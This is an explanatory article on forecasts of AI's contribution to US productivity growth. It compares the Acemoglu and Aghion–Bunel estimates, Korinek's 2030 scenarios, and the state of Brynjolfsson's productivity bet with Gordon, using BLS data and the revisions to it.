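| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Exposure makes the largest difference. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel chose a study that rated the abilities each job requires. They acknowledge that their chosen study doesn't measure shares of GDP. Another task-based study gives 18.5 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure. If they had used 20 percent and kept their other inputs, their estimate would have been 0.23 percentage points a year instead of 0.68.

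Aghion and Bunel's case is stronger on profitability. Both sides use a computer vision study that found AI would pay for itself, at current prices, in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that share for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs keep falling at their recent rate of 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years. A ten-year forecast should allow for AI getting cheaper, though computer vision may be a poor guide to language models.

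For cost savings, Acemoglu averages the writing experiment (40 percent) and the first-month result from customer service (14 percent). Aghion and Bunel use the later customer service result of about 25 percent, after agents had learned the tool, and add the programming trial, which Acemoglu left out because its task was so narrow. The last input makes little difference. Aghion and Bunel kept the value Acemoglu used at the time, which he later lowered. Acemoglu's April 2024 draft put the total gain at 0.71 percent, or less than 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

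Aghion and Bunel vary the first three inputs and get estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's result at the bottom of the range. Their central estimate of 0.68 points would close almost all of the 0.7-point gap between Gordon's growth rate for the 2010s and the 1.8 percent that Brynjolfsson needs, while Acemoglu's would close a tenth of it. Both are estimates of TFP, so capital deepening could add somewhat more.

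Aghion and Bunel also tried a cruder method, assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during electrification and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom. This method gives a higher forecast, but Gordon disputes its assumption that AI is comparable to those inventions.

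### New tasks and faster innovation

Optimists reply that the formula counts savings on tasks people already perform but leaves out faster research and the new work and products that AI makes possible. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to assess AI's whole effect on the economy while setting aside the most important ways AI could affect it. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if more fields come to rely on computing for their discoveries.

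Aghion and Bunel agree that their estimate omits this. They expect AI to make researchers more productive, but note that AI can propose millions of new materials much faster than laboratories can test them. They also see a risk that the few large companies that dominate the data and computing power AI requires will keep out new firms that would otherwise innovate.

In later work, Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto consider whether generative AI is the kind of invention that keeps raising growth. They distinguish three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The electric dynamo was a general purpose technology, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope was an invention in the method of invention, because it made research itself more productive. Acemoglu's formula treats AI like the light bulb, with an effect on growth that ends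 once the technology has spread.

The 2026 review finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. The core technology is clearly improving. A $299 graphics chip in 2024 performed about 50 times as many calculations per second as a $349 chip from 2007, and the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. People have also used the technology to build coding assistants and agents that carry out longer tasks on their own.

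The evidence on research is thinner. AI-related patents rose by about 50 percent, but they reached that level in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned using AI in research during their conference calls. These mentions suggest that companies use AI in research, or at least want investors to think they do, but they aren't evidence that companies discover more as a result.

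Baily and his coauthors also list reasons for caution. Firms may reorganize slowly, as they did with computers, or build more data centers than they need. They add that the gains from older machine learning may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to replace them before productivity growth could rise. All the forecasts above estimate what AI adds to growth, so a forecast could be accurate even if overall productivity growth is disappointing over the decade.

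### Korinek's scenarios for 2030

Korinek now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 he, Charles Jones of Stanford and three coauthors published a model of the US economy with three scenarios for the start of 2030. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which coauthor Peter McCrory called "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

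| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues place the 2023 Brookings forecast near the substantial scenario and Acemoglu's forecast slightly below the modest one. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises much more than TFP because AI takes over work from people and firms invest heavily in the computers and other equipment needed for that work. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI, so labor productivity would also rise much more than TFP.

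The new model gives much less weight to faster innovation than "Machines of Mind" did in 2023. Even in the extreme scenario, better ideas raise labor productivity by only about 0.6 percent by 2030. Research still depends on physical work that AI doesn't speed up, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A lasting increase in research therefore raises productivity to a higher level over several decades but doesn't make it grow faster permanently. "Machines of Mind" had assumed that it would. The authors describe the new result as a probable lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways AI research could improve AI itself.

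In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and almost all the additional income goes to owners of capital. New tasks for people reduce the harm to workers in the other two scenarios. But in this model those tasks change who does the work without adding to output, so they don't produce the extra growth that Acemoglu's critics expect.

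The paper's starting values for mid-2026 allow a rough check on the 2023 forecast. They imply that AI could help with 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. With the substantial scenario's assumptions about the gain per task, that gives about 0.3 percent of extra TFP. An 18 percent rise spread evenly over twenty years would have delivered more than 2 percent by mid-2026. The starting values are deliberately conservative, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected a slow start. But to reach the substantial scenario by 2030, the share of tasks done with AI would have to grow more than eightfold in three and a half years. Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027.

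## What exactly is the bet, who is ahead, and what would a win show?

Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon ends in the last quarter of 2029, almost exactly the date of Korinek's scenarios, but it covers productivity growth from every source, not only AI. Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, and roughly 1 percent a year from now on would be enough for him to win.

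### The terms

The two economists registered the bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the prediction that productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector will average over 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser will give $400 to GiveWell charities, according to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021). GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that he considers the wager "more of a reputational bet".

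Gordon argues that productivity growth of 1.8 percent would be inconsistent with the historical record. He pointed to the 2010s, when growth was 1.1 percent; a rate of 1.8 percent would be more than 60 percent higher. His argument depends on the period chosen. Official figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put average growth since 1947 at 2.1 percent, so 1.8 percent would be slightly slow by postwar standards. It would be fast compared with most years since 1973, apart from the computer boom.

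Brynjolfsson gave three reasons for expecting faster growth:

- **Technology:** AI was improving quickly, and cloud computing was making it available to firms of all sizes.
- **The J-curve:** Telemedicine, online shopping and remote work were about to pay off, because the pandemic had forced people to adopt them early. He also mentioned renewable energy and messenger-RNA vaccines.
- **Economic policy:** Heavy government spending and low interest rates would reduce unemployment and push up wages, which gives firms more reason to save labor.

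AI is central to Brynjolfsson's case, but he could also win the bet because of a lasting gain from remote work or several years of labor shortages.

### Who is ahead?

Each quarter BLS reports average productivity growth since the fourth quarter of 2019, the last one before the pandemic. The average was 2.3 percent at the end of 2021 and fell to 0.6 percent by mid-2022. It had recovered to 2.2 percent by the end of 2025, according to the March 2026 edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs*. The August edition put it at 2.1 percent through the second quarter of 2026.

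Productivity growth was stronger in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates swing widely, so the change over a full year is more informative. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts that change at 2.1 percent.

Brynjolfsson needs productivity growth of roughly 1.2 percent a year over the bet's remaining four years. Ten years at 1.8 percent add up to about 18 percentage points, and growth of 2.2 percent a year from 2020 through 2025 supplied 13.2 of them. That leaves 4.8 points for those four years.

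BLS's productivity index, which sets 2017 at 100, gives a more exact answer. The published averages imply that it was about 105 at the end of 2019. Brynjolfsson wins if it finishes above about 125.5, which is where ten years of 1.8 percent annual growth would take it. The index was 118.9 in the third quarter of 2025, and a rise of 2.1 percent brings it to about 121.4. To reach 125.5 in the remaining three and a quarter years, it would have to grow about 1.0 percent a year.

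| Data through | Average growth since the end of 2019, percent a year | Growth needed from then to the end of 2029, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Mid-2022 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter of 2025 (January 2026 release) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| End of 2025 (March 2026 release) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Second quarter of 2026 (August 2026 release) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (calculated from the index) | about 2.2 | about 1.0 |

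Brynjolfsson would now win even if growth slowed to Gordon's forecast of about 1.3 percent a year for the rest of the decade, which would bring the ten-year average to about 1.9 percent. If growth were 1.5 percent, BLS's figure for 2007–2019, the average would be just under 2.0 percent. If it fell to 1.1 percent, Gordon's figure for the 2010s, the average would be about 1.82 percent, which is too close to call.

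Gordon's best chance is another year like 2022, when productivity fell by 1.5 percent. If that happened over the next four quarters, Brynjolfsson would need productivity to grow by about 2.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade to win.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, copies the bet's wording, and 14 forecasters there give Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. That is a small group, and people on such sites do not always update their forecasts when new data come out. His chances look somewhat better than 66 percent, since productivity has grown by at least 2 percent in each of the last three calendar years.

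### The pandemic and the starting point

The bet starts just before an unusual jump in US productivity. BLS's figures imply that productivity in 2020 averaged about 4 percent above its level at the end of 2019. Much of this rise came from restaurants, hotels and shops closing or cutting back. Output per hour in these businesses is low, so the average for everyone still at work went up without anyone working more efficiently.

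Measured from 2020 as a whole, a later starting point, productivity has grown by only about 1.7 percent a year, which would put Brynjolfsson slightly behind. The bet's wording leaves the baseline open to some argument. Growth "from the first quarter" could include growth during that quarter, which makes the end of 2019 the baseline, as in BLS's averages, or it could mean growth from the level in the first quarter of 2020. The two readings should give similar results, because widespread closures began only in the last weeks of that quarter. Each 1 percent difference in the starting level changes the ten-year average by 0.1 percentage points.

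The pandemic gains did not last. As closed businesses reopened and firms hired quickly, hours worked rose by 4.0 percent in 2022 while output rose by 2.5 percent. By the end of that year, average productivity growth since 2019 was down to about 1.6 percent a year in today's data, close to its pace before the pandemic. Brynjolfsson's whole lead therefore comes from growth since 2023.

### How much could revisions matter?

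In January 2026, BLS (2026) put average productivity growth since 2019 at 2.0 percent. Two months later the figure was 2.2 percent, mostly because BLS had revised its earlier estimates. Once a year it corrects its employment figures using a fuller count of jobs. This time the correction lowered estimated hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The output estimates stayed the same, so estimated output per hour went up.

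The index for the third quarter of 2025 was 117.96 before the correction, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The correction raised it by 0.7 percent to 118.8, which alone added more than 0.1 points to the average. The good fourth quarter that BLS reported at the same time added much less, and most of it later disappeared. BLS first estimated that quarter's productivity growth at an annual rate of 2.8 percent, but by August it had cut this to 1.6 percent because output had grown half as fast as it first thought.

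Revisions to the pandemic years were larger. At the time, BLS data showed average annual growth of 0.6 percent through mid-2022, but the index BLS published in March 2026 implies about 1.7 percent for the same period. The revisions therefore raised the estimated level of productivity in mid-2022 by almost 3 percent. The index is now about 2.5 percent above where steady annual growth of 1.8 percent would have put it, so a similar downward revision would erase Brynjolfsson's lead.

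BLS will also keep revising its figures for 2029 after the bet ends, and the prediction doesn't specify which version of the data counts. If the final average is within about 0.1 points of 1.8 percent, the winner could depend on when someone checks the figures.

### Has the harvest begun?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the 2025 data showed the US economy "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase". His evidence was that BLS had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. If fewer people were producing the same output, productivity must have grown faster than the official figures showed. He estimated that it had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade, but he did not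 claim to have won the bet.

The official figures were lower. BLS first estimated 2025 growth at 2.2 percent and had revised it to 2.1 percent by August. Growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.5 percent, closer to Brynjolfsson's estimate. By either measure 2025 was a good year, but annual growth was faster in 2024, at 3.0 percent, so it is hard to call 2025 a turning point.

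In mid-2021, Brynjolfsson and the economist Georgios Petropoulos wrote that productivity growth of 5.4 percent in the first quarter was probably the start of a boom to match the 1990s. Productivity fell the following year. The evidence for a pickup is much better now because it covers almost four years.

Since the end of 2022, productivity has grown by about 2.7 percent a year. ChatGPT came out at about that time, so it is tempting to connect the two. But growth was fastest at the beginning, when few firms used generative AI:

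| Four quarters ending | Productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 3.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

If generative AI were the main cause of the pickup, growth should have risen as more people used it. A rebound from the bad year of 2022 could be hiding such a rise, since it would have added most to growth in 2023 and less each year after. Even so, the pattern isn't evidence that generative AI was the main cause.

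The size of the pickup is also a problem for that idea. Productivity is now about 4.5 percent higher than if it had kept growing at 1.5 percent a year after 2019. Korinek's starting values for mid-2026 imply that generative AI had added about 0.3 percent to TFP. Investment in AI equipment could make generative AI's effect on labor productivity somewhat larger, but even double that amount would explain less than a seventh of the gap.

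A 2026 paper by Federal Reserve staff similarly finds small effects from AI so far and attributes the pickup in productivity growth mainly to factors that predate generative AI.

### Older AI or the aftermath of the pandemic?

Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson's coauthor on the J-curve, also thinks generative AI is too new to affect the national figures. He expects Brynjolfsson to win, but believes the AI now raising productivity is the machine learning of the 2010s. This fits the lag argument well, since a technology that firms adopted around 2017 should be raising productivity by now. McAfee, who reported Rock's view, co-founded Workhelix with Rock and Brynjolfsson. The company advises businesses on adopting AI, so all three have a commercial interest in the optimistic account.

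Rock's explanation has two difficulties. Syverson thinks firms invested too little in AI before 2020 to slow measured growth noticeably. If he is right, the capital they built is unlikely to have sped up measured growth by more than half a point a year. Manufacturing is also a natural place to look for gains from older AI, yet productivity there has grown by only 0.5 percent a year since 2019. That is up from 0.1 percent a year over the previous twelve years, but much slower than in the rest of the economy.

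Gordon has an explanation that doesn't require AI. In a 2022 working paper, he and Hassan Sayed argued that firms in recent recessions cut hours by more than the fall in output justified, which temporarily raised productivity. When firms later rehire, hours grow faster than output and productivity growth is weak. They used this to explain both the slow productivity growth after the 2008–2009 recession and the jump in 2020. They also found that the pandemic gains came mostly from service industries whose employees could work from home.

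This account fits the fall in productivity in 2022 and part of the rebound in 2023, when output grew by 3.1 percent and hours by only 1.1 percent. It fits the years since less well. Hours have barely changed since 2023 while output has kept growing by about 2.5 to 3 percent a year, which looks more like a lasting improvement than a swing in hiring. Gordon and Sayed's argument also raises a problem for Gordon's side of the bet. If rehiring held down productivity growth in the 2010s, then that decade's 1.1 percent rate understates the economy's normal pace, and some of the pickup is a return to normal.

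Comparing industries could help separate these explanations. Syverson (2026) calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. A sector with a tenth of the hours and 5 percent growth, for example, contributes half a percentage point. He then compared these contributions with the share of companies in each sector that use AI, weighted by employment, from a 2025 Census Bureau survey. If AI caused the pickup, sectors that use it heavily should account for more of the growth.

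Such a comparison can't settle the question alone, because the sectors that adopt AI first, such as software, were often improving quickly before they had it. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics points out that output in information and communications rose while employment fell. Successful automation would produce that pattern, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and could have been cutting staff they didn't need. In August 2026, Syverson's conclusion about AI's role was "we do not yet know for sure".

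### What would a win show?

The bet depends only on output and hours, so a gain from AI counts the same as a gain from remote work, better management or a change in which industries employ people. Brynjolfsson could win for reasons that have little to do with AI, and so far that appears to be happening. He could also be right about AI and still lose. If AI added half a point to annual growth for the rest of the decade, but a recession and weak investment reduced growth from all other sources to 0.3 percent, the average would finish below 1.8 percent.

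A win for Brynjolfsson would still count against part of what Gordon believes. Whatever the reason, growth since 2019 has been much faster than Gordon expected. Productivity in the nonfarm business sector has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since the end of 2007, when his forecast of 1.3 percent for the total economy begins. That forecast has at least six years left to run, but another three years of growth at 2 percent or more would make the 2010s look like an exception. Such growth would not refute his view that computers and AI matter less than electricity did, because about 2 percent is only average for the period since 1947.

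The margin would be more informative than who wins. If productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year from now on, Brynjolfsson will win with an average of about 1.9 percent, even though growth will have slowed sharply just as AI use was spreading. If it grows by 3 percent a year, the average will be about 2.4 percent, and explanations based on the pandemic will be much harder to defend. In Korinek's substantial scenario, most of AI's effect comes after 2027, so growth in 2028 and 2029 is a better test of Brynjolfsson's ideas about AI than the average for the decade.

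McAfee thinks the bet deserves a wide audience because productivity determines how quickly living standards rise. Over long periods it largely does, but in the year to the second quarter of 2026 hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 percent even though productivity rose by 2.2 percent. Workers received 52.9 percent of the sector's output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since BLS's records began in 1947.
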